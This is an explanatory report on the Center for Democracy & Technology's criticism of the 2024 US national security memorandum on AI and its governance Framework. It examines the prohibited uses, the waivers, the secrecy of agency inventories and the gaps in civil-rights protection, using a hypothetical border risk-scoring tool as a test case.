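# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's response to the 2024 national security memorandum on AI

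## What the memorandum and its framework required

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan US nonprofit that says it promotes civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age (CDT, 2025). On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on the use of artificial intelligence by the military, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. With it came a rulebook, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security (the Framework). CDT welcomed some of the guardrails but criticized the secrecy, the exceptions and the gaps in civil rights protection.

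President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

### Why there were two sets of rules

The split between ordinary and national security uses of AI goes back to Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order left ordinary federal use to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. For national security, Section 4.8, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the president's national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to produce a draft memorandum on AI in national security systems and in military and intelligence work. The draft had to include risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons" (roughly, citizens and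 permanent residents) and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people. It also had to promote the adoption of AI and address adversaries' use of it.

OMB finished first, issuing Memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by OMB's director, Young (2024), required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and most of them to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. It also set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. None of this applied to AI used as a component of a national security system. For that, the memo referred to the forthcoming national security memorandum and to existing policies, including the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. National security AI therefore had rules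 before October 2024, but no common minimum that every agency had to meet.

Everything then turns on what counts as a national security system. Congress defined the term in the statute that Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) reproduces, and the Framework borrowed that definition. According to the fuller text that NIST, the federal standards institute, gives, the category takes in any information system, run by an agency or its contractor, that involves:

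- intelligence activities;
- code-making and code-breaking for national security;
- command and control of military forces;
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.

The definition of a national security system also covers systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, except routine business software such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. Systems that are always protected as classified count too. The definition covers a database of intercepted phone calls, for example, but ordinarily not the software that pays the analysts who search it.

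Which rules applied therefore depended on the system, and a single agency could be subject to both sets. The Defense Department's ordinary office software fell under M-24-10, while an AI tool inside a Treasury Department intelligence system fell under the Framework. Every federal use of AI had to follow one or the other, apart from exceptions such as basic research and testing a product before buying it. In DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an annotated copy of NSM-25, outside experts criticized the term "national security systems" as too broad and worried that agencies would apply it inconsistently. They may well be right, but Congress set the breadth of the term, and the White House chose to write separate rules for the systems it covers.

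### What NSM-25 was for

CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the memorandum as nearly 40 pages long, and most of those pages are not about civil liberties. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three aims: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to build international agreement on how to govern AI. The first aim covered visas for AI specialists, computing facilities, protection against foreign spies and voluntary government testing of the most advanced commercial models.

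The memorandum's safeguards were mainly in subsection 4.2, which ordered the Framework and required it to cover prohibited uses, high-impact uses, minimum practices, an inventory, training, whistleblower protection and a process for waivers. The memorandum also called for the Framework to be public and as consistent as possible with OMB's rules, to the extent feasible and lawful.

### How the Framework sorted uses of AI

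The rules classified uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The same language model could be subject to no mandatory safeguards when used to summarize foreign newspapers, and to a dozen when used to help decide who was a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against the definitions.

Some uses were off the table. Under the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

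- profile, target or track people solely for exercising legal rights such as free speech and assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or burden the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people over race, ethnicity, national origin, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
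- infer religion, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone, meaning data about the body such as face scans;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country;
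- circulate intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to the reader;
- take the human out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The immigration item bars an activity outright, while the items on casualty estimates and intelligence reports allow the activity with conditions. Other items depend on a qualifier such as "solely" or "unlawfully".

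The Framework allowed high-impact uses of AI only under certain conditions. A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen serious risks to people's safety, privacy or rights, to national security, or to democratic values and international norms. Because agencies could argue over that definition, the Framework also listed activities that it presumed to be high-impact whenever AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. The list included tracking or identifying someone in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist or an insider threat where that could affect their liberty, job or immigration status, and determining immigration status. It also covered work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials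 that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon, malicious software that rewrites its own code or spreads without human oversight, and the use of AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis.

One entry included the categories that M-24-10 presumed to affect rights or safety, but only where the activity was in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. That entry did not protect foreigners abroad, who had to rely on the general definition or another entry. The existing Pentagon directive continued to govern autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

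The lists of prohibited and high-impact uses overlap on purpose. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security ran a classified system that scored visa applicants for links to terrorism. The framework prohibited the use if the system issued the final refusal, or if it flagged people solely for exercising protected rights, such as by joining a lawful protest in Chicago. If the score weighed heavily in a human officer's decision, the use was allowed but high-impact, both as a terrorism classification and as an immigration determination. If the system only sorted paperwork by language, probably neither list applied.

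The Framework had a separate class for uses affecting federal personnel, which covered AI whose output was "a significant basis" for a decision with serious effects on service members, civilian employees or people with a job offer. The examples were hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal, and assessments of job performance or of physical and mental health. "A significant basis" seems easier to meet than "a principal basis", so the Framework arguably applied more broadly to the government's treatment of its own staff than to its treatment of everyone else.

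The Framework did not require minimum practices for uses outside these classes, but it encouraged agencies to apply them. Department heads could add to the lists to suit their missions.

### What agencies had to do before using high-impact AI

The minimum practices applied to new systems and those already in use. Agencies had 180 days to begin following them, which put the deadline in late April 2025, three months into the next administration.

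An agency had to begin with a written risk and impact assessment stating what the AI was for, what benefit the agency expected, and why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency could include figures, but qualitative analysis was enough. It had to weigh the expected benefit against the risks, including the ways the system might fail. It also had to examine where the data came from, whether it suited the purpose, and whether it covered the range of inputs the system would receive in real use. If the agency could not see a commercial model's training data, it had to get an adequate description from the supplier. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system.

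The agency next had to test the system in realistic conditions. If it could not confirm that the system worked as intended and that the risks were sufficiently controlled, it was again supposed to stop. A reviewer from outside the development team then had to evaluate the system for its planned use, "to the extent practicable". That reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer. The agency also had to look for causes of unlawful discrimination or harmful bias and mitigate what it found. Where applicable, this included checking whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. These requirements are serious on paper, but they leave the agency that wants the system to judge whether it is good enough.

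Other practices concerned the people who used and oversaw the AI. Operators needed training on the particular product, including its limits and expected failures. Agencies had to counter "automation bias", the habit of deferring to a computer's answer because a computer gave it. They also had to make someone clearly accountable for decisions based on AI, set up a way to refer hard cases to senior leaders, and give staff protected channels for reporting unsafe or prohibited uses. Once a system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it, hold periodic human reviews and address new risks. Chief AI officers could waive individual practices for up to a year at a time.

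The Framework gave federal personnel further protections. Agencies had to consult the workforce about AI that affected it and, "as appropriate", notify individuals and obtain their consent. They also had to tell employees and applicants when AI had informed an adverse decision, such as a refusal of access to classified information, and give them a way to dispute it before a human being, where practicable and lawful. The Framework's minimum practices did not require equivalent notice or appeal for travelers classified as security threats with the help of AI.

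### The administration's case for the rules

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington on the day of its release. He spoke mostly about speed, arguing that America's lead in AI was not guaranteed and that having the best models would not help if rivals put theirs to use sooner. The memorandum also warned of "losing ground to strategic competitors". In a press briefing quoted in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024), a senior official was blunter, naming China as a rival that might spring a "strategic surprise" if the United States failed to adopt the technology.

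Sullivan justified the dozen compliance steps by arguing that "uncertainty breeds caution". Officials who doubt that a system is safe or reliable are slower to try it, so clear standards should speed adoption. He cited the precedent of early railroads, where safety standards gave operators the confidence and compatibility to run trains faster.

The argument has some merit. A program manager who does not know whether a tool is allowed has good reason to avoid it, and a published list of forbidden uses can quickly settle some of those doubts. But assessments, realistic tests and outside reviews also take time, and the speech offered an analogy rather than evidence from an agency that had tried this approach. Sullivan said that preventing misuse "will not slow us down", but NSM-25 ordered a waiver process to balance the safeguards against the need to use AI for critical missions, which implies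 that the safeguards could sometimes get in the way.

The administration also wanted rules that it could change quickly. Sullivan said that an AI application might look fundamentally different in six weeks and that unforeseen legal problems might appear. According to the White House fact sheet, the Framework complemented OMB's guidance and could be updated regularly to keep pace with the technology. R Street Institute's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* also says the Framework was deliberately kept separate from the memorandum to make changes easier. Updates went through the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of second-ranking officials from the national security departments, and did not need a new presidential memorandum or a vote in Congress.

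The committee could delete a prohibited use as easily as it could add one when a new danger appeared. The R Street Institute wanted continuous review so that the lists would not "unduly" limit what national security agencies could do with AI.

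## What CDT said, and what it had asked for

CDT responded the day the White House released the memorandum, but press accounts give only a short version of its response. Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, said it was critical that uses of AI be "subject to democratic accountability notwithstanding legitimate needs for secrecy", according to Space War, a military news site. He asked the White House and Congress to ensure oversight and added, "We cannot rely on national security agencies to grade their own homework." Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* that CDT and the American Civil Liberties Union both thought the memorandum did not go far enough and relied too much on agencies to police themselves.

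Jain accepted that some secrecy is legitimate, and these remarks focus more on who checks the agencies than on which uses of AI the rules should forbid. CDT's detailed reasoning dates from May and July 2024, when the White House was still preparing the memorandum, so CDT may have shifted on some points by October. In January 2025 Jain also contributed to an annotated version of the memorandum by DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, but its summary combines the views of ten contributors without identifying Jain's.

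### Why CDT thought haste would damage security

In *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024), the deputy director of CDT's Security and Surveillance Project told the House Homeland Security Committee on 22 May that careless use of AI would hurt both security and civil liberties. If an agency trains a system on selective data and uses it to generate leads, investigators waste time on the bad leads while real dangers go unattended. When a face-matching system keeps raising false alarms, staff may also stop taking the alarms seriously and miss a real one.

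Sullivan would argue in October that good rules make agencies faster. Laperruque argued that rolling out bad tools quickly is no advantage, and that people who talk about an AI "arms race" should ask what the country is racing towards. The two positions are compatible, which may help explain why the Framework included much of what Laperruque asked for.

The testimony set out seven principles. Agencies should use proper training data, test systems independently, use them only for their intended purpose, and have trained staff corroborate the results. They should also have internal governance, safeguards for rights, and institutions that provide transparency and oversight. Laperruque wanted OMB's Memo M-24-10 to be the baseline for the national security rules.

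Laperruque wanted independent experts to test a system before an agency bought it and regularly afterwards, using methods open enough for peer review and the same settings as the real deployment. The Framework did require realistic testing, but it accepted an agency's own chief AI officer as the outside reviewer, which is a much weaker form of independence than Laperruque wanted.

### The evidence from facial recognition

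Most of the testimony's evidence came from facial recognition, which the government had used for law enforcement and security for roughly a decade. Poor light, low resolution or a bad angle makes a reliable match less likely, and no clear line separates usable photos from useless ones. Training data also affects accuracy, and Laperruque cited a NIST study in which some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

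Many police forces and the FBI had configured their systems to return a list of possible matches for every search, however unreliable the matches were. According to a 2019 FBI privacy assessment, the list contained two to fifty photos, with twenty as the default. An officer who receives twenty faces from an expensive computer system may well assume that one of them is the suspect.

Some police also altered the pictures, using computer-generated imagery to fill in missing parts of a face. New York detectives once searched with photos of the actor Woody Harrelson because their suspect looked like him. Laperruque linked misidentifications to the arrest and jailing of innocent people, some of whom lost jobs or ran up enormous legal bills. In South Florida, police had run facial recognition searches on peaceful protesters.

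This is good evidence about policing but weaker evidence about intelligence work. The 100-fold figure describes the worst results in a 2019 study, and Laperruque acknowledged claims that some systems have overcome the problem. None of the examples involves a classified system. Outsiders know about these failures because researchers could test the products and journalists could trace the arrests. They couldn't run the same checks on national security agencies because the public had no broad list of the AI those agencies were using. Laperruque treated that gap as a reason for oversight, which seems right, though the gap also left CDT arguing by analogy with policing.

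### Language models and surveillance targets

Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and previously worked on AI risks at Meta, extended the argument to newer systems at a public forum on 11 July. The forum was held by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. *Full Statement of Miranda Bogen* (2024) cites, among other examples, work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The models were more likely to suggest convicting speakers of African American Vernacular English of crimes, and sentencing them to death, than speakers of standard American English. Bogen warned that common performance and safety tests are unlikely to detect many such biases.

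Another problem is that training an AI model involves a good deal of randomness. Research on predictive systems had found that for some people the errors vary so much that the result is effectively random, so the same traveler might get a different answer if an agency retrained such a system. Language models also invent facts, even when users ask for citations or step-by-step reasoning. If the stated reasoning does not match what produced the answer, an analyst cannot tell whether the answer rests on evidence, a coincidence in the data, or information the agency had no authority to use.

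The models in those studies are long out of date, and some of the failures may be too. Bogen's legal examples are less dated. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, even if the agency doesn't suspect them of a crime, threatening activity or working for a foreign power. An AI system could analyze data on the hundreds of thousands of people agencies had targeted in the past, including their locations and communication patterns, and "nominate" new people who resembled them. The law would do little to prevent this. Bogen thought an AI recommendation might even be enough by itself to justify a preliminary FBI investigation, since agents can open one on "any allegation or information" that points to a possible crime or security threat.

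Intelligence analysts sometimes justify a target by choosing a reason from a drop-down menu. Bogen argued that "AI recommendation" should not be on the menu, or should never be enough unless the analyst also identifies other evidence. Bogen also argued that a person should approve any action that may affect someone's rights, and should have the training and opportunity to refuse. Otherwise the approver becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a machine without really controlling it.

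AI might also help agencies get around rules that assume a human reader. In 2023, PCLOB had recommended that staff get court approval before reviewing the results of a Section 702 search for an American's communications. If Congress made that the law, FBI agents could have an AI system read the messages and report on the person, then claim that no human had reviewed them. The Framework's list of prohibited uses did not directly address this. Its categories depend mostly on what an agency does to people with AI, while this dispute would be over whether the agency had read their messages at all.

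### The watchdog CDT wanted

Laperruque and Bogen both wanted a new independent body to oversee AI in national security. Laperruque proposed that Congress create a bipartisan AI Oversight Board inside the executive branch, with security clearances and access to every national security use of AI. The board would promote compliance in classified settings, publish reports, press for declassification, and recommend changes to the administration and Congress.

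The model was PCLOB, and Laperruque pointed to its 2014 review of the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The board found that the program had no meaningful counterterrorism value, contrary to its defenders' claims, and Congress outlawed it the next year. PCLOB's reports on Section 702 also led to the declassification of hundreds of facts about that program. An outsider without a clearance could not have made the 2014 finding or brought about the declassification.

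Bogen told PCLOB that its mandate was too narrow and its resources too limited for this job. The board oversees programs with at least one counterterrorism purpose, so AI used on the battlefield, in covert operations or to screen intelligence analysts might fall outside its reach. Bogen called for a "PCLOB for AI" and suggested that the existing board concentrate on a few publicly announced investigations in the meantime. Neither document proposed letting the new body order an agency to switch off a system. Its influence would have depended on access, publicity and whether Congress acted on its findings.

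Laperruque did not want the board to carry the whole load. Congress should also:

- require agencies to review impact assessments, internal guidelines, legal analyses and studies of effectiveness for declassification, with an unclassified summary where heavy redactions made a document hard to understand;
- require annual reports on the types of AI and data in use, the activities they served, how many people they affected and how, and how many court cases included evidence derived from AI;
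- make funding for new AI conditional on oversight of this kind;
- write safeguards into law for the AI technologies most dangerous to rights.

CDT had already proposed limiting facial recognition to serious crimes and requiring warrants, accuracy standards and disclosure to people under arrest. It had also proposed limits on how far police could rely on a match.

The case for legislation was that an agency should not be able to roll back its own limits. This concern applies to the Framework, which the Deputies Committee could rewrite. However, Laperruque and Bogen were asking for more than any presidential memorandum could deliver, and some of their demands were really addressed to Congress.

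One of Bogen's requests was well within the White House's power. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security do both ordinary and national security work, so Bogen wanted them to follow OMB's rules by default and apply the national security rules only to specific programs. PCLOB could then check whether agencies were using "national security" as a pretext to avoid the ordinary rules.

### The July letter and what came of it

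CDT was also among the twelve organizations and three individual experts that signed a July 2024 coalition letter to Sullivan and Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that also signed, has published the letter. The signatories raised the same concern about secrecy and bias. They added that many of the underlying programs, such as watchlists and border searches, had vague standards and had never been meaningfully tested to see whether they worked, a problem that has little to do with AI. Automating such programs expands them without giving any better reason to think they work.

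The first of the signatories' three demands was for transparency and outside oversight. They wanted the government to disclose which systems the memorandum covered and how agencies used them, and to report regularly to congressional committees and PCLOB. They asked for stronger privacy and civil rights offices inside agencies, which had often failed to resist operational pressure, and for waivers only when strictly necessary and for a limited time. They also urged the administration to work with Congress to expand PCLOB or build an equivalent.

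The White House met part of what CDT had asked for. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* had sections on inventories, oversight and transparency, and the experts DFRLab assembled praised its provisions for unclassified reports and for involving privacy and civil liberties officials. Waivers expired, but the grounds for them were fairly broad. Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* notes that an agency could seek one if a safeguard would itself "increase risks to privacy, civil liberties, or safety", among other reasons. The Framework did not create an outside overseer, CDT's most frequent request.

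The second demand was to align the rules with M-24-10, including detailed standards for testing, procurement and algorithmic fairness. The signatories pointed out that agencies use some of the same systems for both ordinary enforcement and national security, for example at ports of entry, and that commercial AI products are used throughout government. The coalition got much of what it wanted on this demand. Miller and Lennett describe the Framework as a national security counterpart to M-24-10, and the Framework's assessments, realistic testing and checks for bias follow the same approach. The largest gap was that M-24-10 provided notice and appeal for members of the public harmed by AI, while the Framework provided them only for federal personnel.

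Finally, the coalition wanted the United States to commit to existing law on civil rights, human rights and war, to collect only the data that particular programs needed, and to identify uses so dangerous that it must ban or heavily restrict them. The letter named eight kinds of use:

| Use named in the letter | What the Framework did |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance, including biometric surveillance | No general ban; minimum practices for real-time identification from biometrics alone for military or police action |
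| Selecting targets for attack | No general ban; required testing and trained oversight for AI estimates of civilian casualties |
| Sentiment analysis and emotion recognition | Ban on inferring emotional states, with an exception for "lawful and justified" reasons |
| Profiling and risk scoring | Minimum practices for classifying people as terrorists or insider threats; bans on some discriminatory uses |
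| Tracking protected speech and other activities | Ban only if the agency targeted people solely for exercising their rights |
| Predictive policing | Minimum practices, through M-24-10's categories, for uses with a US connection |
| Social media monitoring | The same minimum practices for law enforcement monitoring with a US connection |
| Immigration enforcement | Ban on AI making certain final decisions; minimum practices for determining immigration status |

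None of the eight became an outright ban. But the letter had asked for bans or heavy restrictions, so the White House could fairly reply that it had restricted most of the eight. How heavy those restrictions were depends on the qualifiers. In Just Security, a co-author of the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asked whether the memorandum meaningfully limited national security AI and answered "kind of, maybe", because it had so many exceptions.

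## Secrecy, exceptions and civil rights: the criticisms tested against the text

To test the wording, suppose that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that inspects people arriving in the country, has a tool that gives every traveler at an airport a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is based on travel history, visa records, social media posts and a face scan, and officers take anyone who scores above 80 aside for a second inspection. Immigration staff use the scores to look for people likely to overstay a visa, and an intelligence unit uses the same scores to look for terrorists.

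The tool is fictional but similar to real ones. *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, a Just Security article published before the memorandum, mentions risk scoring of travelers among the tools on which DHS and the FBI had already released privacy documents.

### Which rulebook applied

M-24-10 covered the tool unless CBP was using it "as a component of a National Security System". If the immigration staff ran it in an ordinary database and the intelligence unit ran a separate copy on a classified network, M-24-10 would have covered the first copy and the Framework the second. If they shared a single system, the answer was less clear, because neither document had a rule for systems with mixed purposes. The legal definition of a national security system includes systems that involve intelligence activities, so CBP could plausibly have put the whole tool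 under the Framework, including the search for likely overstayers.

Just Security had asked for public criteria and examples to settle such cases, especially at DHS and the FBI, and for an outside office to review each agency's claim that a system belonged in the national security category. The Framework simply adopted the statutory definition. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, one of the experts whose reactions Just Security collected after the release, complained that outsiders would struggle to assess the guardrails without knowing which ones applied to a given program.

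Whether M-24-10 or the Framework applied mattered much more at DHS than at the CIA. OMB's director, Young, had exempted the intelligence agencies from M-24-10's minimum practices, and had excused both them and the Defense Department from publicly listing their individual uses of AI. The Framework mostly added duties for those agencies, but a DHS tool that moved from M-24-10 to the Framework lost some safeguards.

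### What the government could keep secret

The most obvious secret was the memorandum's classified annex. The White House wrote that it "addresses additional sensitive national security issues" and named only one, countering adversaries' use of AI. R Street's *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* pointed out that the public therefore could not see the full memorandum, even though the think tank worried about too many limits on AI rather than too few. Nothing in the public text suggests that the annex loosened the Framework, but nobody without a clearance could check.

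The inventories matter more for CBP's tool. Under the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year and "report the inventory to the APNSA" (the president's national security adviser). Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose, the expected benefits, the risks and how the agency was managing them. That is roughly what an outsider would want to know, but the Framework did not require agencies to publish any of it, even in shortened form, or to send it to Congress.

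Agencies did have to make some things public:

- any categories of prohibited or high-impact AI that a department added to the standard lists, though these could have classified annexes;
- each department's guidance to its own components, "to the extent feasible and appropriate";
- a yearly count of waivers, and how many were still active;
- a yearly report from the officials who oversaw AI, unclassified "to the greatest extent practicable" and public as far as secrecy rules allowed.

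The waiver count is the firmest of these requirements because it had to be unclassified. But the duty to publish it was clear only for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Other department heads, including the Secretary of Homeland Security, had to publish a count "as appropriate".

M-24-10 would have required DHS to list the scoring tool in an inventory on its website, leaving out sensitive details. The entry would have included a plain-language description, a label showing that the tool affected people's rights and some account of the risks. Under the Framework, DHS could have met every publication requirement without revealing that the tool existed. The annual oversight report might have mentioned it, but Patel noted that such reports had often been sanitized and short on detail.

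The government's best reply is that disclosure helps the people the tool is meant to find. A smuggler who learns that a one-way ticket adds 20 points will buy a return ticket. The White House also had a newer concern, that AI systems can extract hidden information from documents that officials have redacted or made anonymous. A partial release that was safe ten years earlier might no longer be safe.

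This is a good reason to hide the formula, the threshold and perhaps some of the data sources, but not the tool's existence, its error rate or the number of people it sends to a second inspection. A smuggler gains very little from knowing that 4% of travelers are wrongly flagged. Just Security cited as precedent the requirement that the government review significant opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance and release as much of them as practicable. Those opinions typically describe how a program works and any rules the agency broke, sometimes with operational details removed.

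DHS and the FBI also published privacy assessments under older rules, so the Framework was not the public's only source of information. But the assessments were unreliable. Agencies often issued them years after a system went into use, and the FBI did not mention AI in its assessment of the system it uses to score tips.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, called national security AI a "double black box" because opaque algorithms operate inside secret programs. Deeks cared less about publishing everything than about making agencies justify their decisions to someone removed from the work, and noted that the memorandum required no reports to Congress. This is close to CDT's position.

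### How the qualifiers narrowed the bans

The Framework's list of prohibited uses barred agencies only from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the things listed. If CBP's tool unintentionally sent Muslim travelers to a second inspection three times as often as others, the ban on discrimination would probably not apply. A sentence just before the list barred any use of AI that broke the law or posed "unacceptable levels of risk", whatever the agency intended, but the only test it gave for unacceptable risk was the list that followed.

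The largest loophole came from the word "solely" in the rule that agencies could not target people "based solely on their exercise of rights protected under the Constitution". For example, CBP might use a tool to score a traveler, a US citizen who has criticized American foreign policy online and attended a protest. If the tool adds 30 points for the posts and nothing else, and CBP designed it to do that, the use is prohibited. But if it also adds five points for a one-way ticket, CBP can argue that speech was not the only basis. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union and Patel both made this objection, and Toomey said that DHS and the FBI had long got around such limits by citing some further reason, however vague.

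Some qualifier is defensible, because a ban on considering any protected speech would require an officer to ignore a traveler's post praising a bombing, even if the traveler had just bought the ingredients for a bomb. But instead of "solely", the administration could have used "a principal basis" or "a significant basis", as the Framework did elsewhere, and either phrase would have made this ban much harder to avoid. It could also have required enough evidence to justify the targeting without the speech.

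The ban on using AI to "unlawfully disadvantage" people over race, religion or national origin mostly forbids what the law already forbids. The word "unlawfully" has a purpose, because immigration law treats citizens of different countries differently, and a flat ban could prohibit software that correctly applies the visa rules. Restating the law can also help staff recognize and report violations. But it doesn't protect travelers when the law is permissive or unsettled, and border officers have unusually wide powers to question and search people.

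The ban on emotion detection had the loosest exception, for any "lawful and justified reason". The Framework gave one example, staff health, but introduced it with "such as", so other reasons could qualify. CBP might want the airport camera to raise the scores of travelers who look nervous, and could argue that catching smugglers is a lawful and justified reason, though a nervous face may not be a sign of smuggling. The minimum practices would still apply, because M-24-10's list of sensitive uses included detecting emotions and the Framework applied that list to activities in the United States.

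Suresh Venkatasubramanian, co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, found the Framework "more promising" than the memorandum. Venkatasubramanian was encouraged to see emotion detection on the list at all, while noting the caveat, and gave the administration credit for going further than it had to. That credit seems fair. The list showed agencies which uses the White House considered dangerous, and several items could stop a crude or badly disguised abuse, though they were much less likely to stop an agency with competent lawyers. The experts DFRLab assembled similarly called some of the prohibitions narrowly drafted.

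### The waiver rule

A chief AI officer could not waive a prohibition. Waivers applied only to the minimum practices. M-24-10 had its own waivers, and the two rules were closer than the criticism of the Framework might suggest:

| | The Framework | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The agency's chief AI officer, who could not delegate the decision | The same |
| Whom the officer consulted | Privacy and civil liberties officers "or other relevant agency officials" | Other relevant officials |
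| Grounds | The practice would add to the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"; or would do "exceptionally grave damage to national security" | The practice would increase risks to safety or rights "overall", or would be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations |
| Duration | Up to one year, renewable | No fixed limit, but the agency had to certify each waiver every year |
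| Whom the officer told | Agency leadership immediately; the department head and national security adviser within three days | OMB within 30 days |
| What the public saw | The number of waivers, and possibly more in privacy officers' reports | A summary of each waiver and the reason for it, as far as law and policy allowed |

Both rules required a written decision based on a risk assessment of the particular system. The Framework was stricter about deadlines but looser about the grounds for a waiver, partly because it left out the word "overall". M-24-10 required the officer to find that a practice increased risks overall, which means weighing the risks it added against those it reduced. Under the Framework, an officer could arguably waive a practice that created a small safety risk even if it prevented a large risk to civil liberties. But both rules included the ground that agencies would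 find easiest to invoke, an impediment to critical operations.

If testing the scoring tool for demographic bias would take six months and CBP wanted it running before the summer travel season, the chief AI officer could decide that the delay would impede critical operations and waive the test for a year. The national security adviser would receive the justification within three days. If DHS published its waiver count, the public would see it rise from six to seven. Under M-24-10, DHS would normally have had to publish a summary of this waiver and explain it.

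Privacy officers also had to include the scope, justification and evidence for every waiver in their regular reports, subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods. Patel thought this provision might be important, but wanted to see how much information it produced.

Agencies had another way to avoid the safeguards, which got less attention. Both rulebooks presumed that certain uses needed safeguards. Under M-24-10, a chief AI officer could decide that a particular system was an exception, but had to document a risk assessment, tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where possible. The Framework set out no procedure for rebutting its presumption and did not require agencies to report when they did so. If CBP concluded that its score did not "significantly influence" officers' decisions, it could skip the minimum practices without a waiver, and the tool would appear in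 neither the inventory nor the waiver count.

Deeks thought that a process led by the National Security Council should generally review high-impact operations, and that agencies should have to meet a high bar to avoid review. That would at least have put the decision before people who had no deadline for deploying the tool.

### The argument that the limits went too far

The R Street Institute had the opposite concern. On the day of the release, it warned that adversaries would ignore guardrails, so the United States had to make sure its own did not cause it to fall behind. Brandon Pugh of the institute added that nobody could yet appreciate all the advantages and disadvantages of such a fast-changing technology. If that is right, qualifiers and waivers are a sensible precaution. A flat ban written in 2024 might block something valuable in 2026, and an agency facing an emergency could need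 an answer within hours.

The argument is strongest in cyber defense or combat, where the government has to keep up with its opponent. It is much weaker for airport screening, because China's refusal to test its own systems for bias would not make CBP's scores more accurate, and inaccurate scores would waste officers' time, as Laperruque had warned.

R Street's same-day analysis and Pugh's comment also didn't name a useful application that the lists blocked, though perhaps that is a lot to expect of early reactions. But most of the prohibited uses were either already illegal or allowed under conditions, and it is hard to see which of them a responsible agency would have missed.

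### Discrimination, watchlists and the traveler's remedies

Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press counted 16 mentions of "civil rights" and 45 of "safety" in the memorandum. He suspected that the phrases had become boilerplate in a document whose main purpose was to get AI into every part of the security services. The Framework's minimum practices are a better guide than word counts to how far the policy protected civil rights and safety.

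CBP's tool fell into several high-impact categories. M-24-10's list, which the Framework incorporated, included immigration-related risk assessments of people traveling to the United States. The Framework's own entries on admission decisions and on classifying people as terrorists or any "other national security threat" also covered the tool. It is therefore hard to argue that the Framework left out watchlists and border decisions.

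The Framework borrowed M-24-10's list of uses but not all of the protections attached to them. Both required agencies to check for bias, but M-24-10 also required them to look for proxies, meaning data that stand in for a protected characteristic. A tool with no information on religion can still learn to penalize travelers who order halal meals or fly from certain cities. If CBP has no data on travelers' religion, it can't detect this by comparing error rates between religious groups, so the check for proxies may be the only one that works.

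M-24-10 also required agencies to consult affected communities, and to stop using AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The Framework had only its general test of benefits against risks, so an agency could weigh unfairness to some travelers against better security for everyone else. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, objected to a similar weakness in an American-led declaration on military AI that the Framework directed the armed forces to follow. Chengeta argued that international human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, while the declaration referred only to minimizing bias.

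The ban on biometric inference offered limited help because it covered only inferences "relying solely on biometrics data". CBP could not guess a traveler's ethnicity from a face scan alone, but the ban did not stop it from combining the scan with a surname and place of birth, which would probably give a better guess. The ban also did not prevent CBP from using the scan to identify the traveler.

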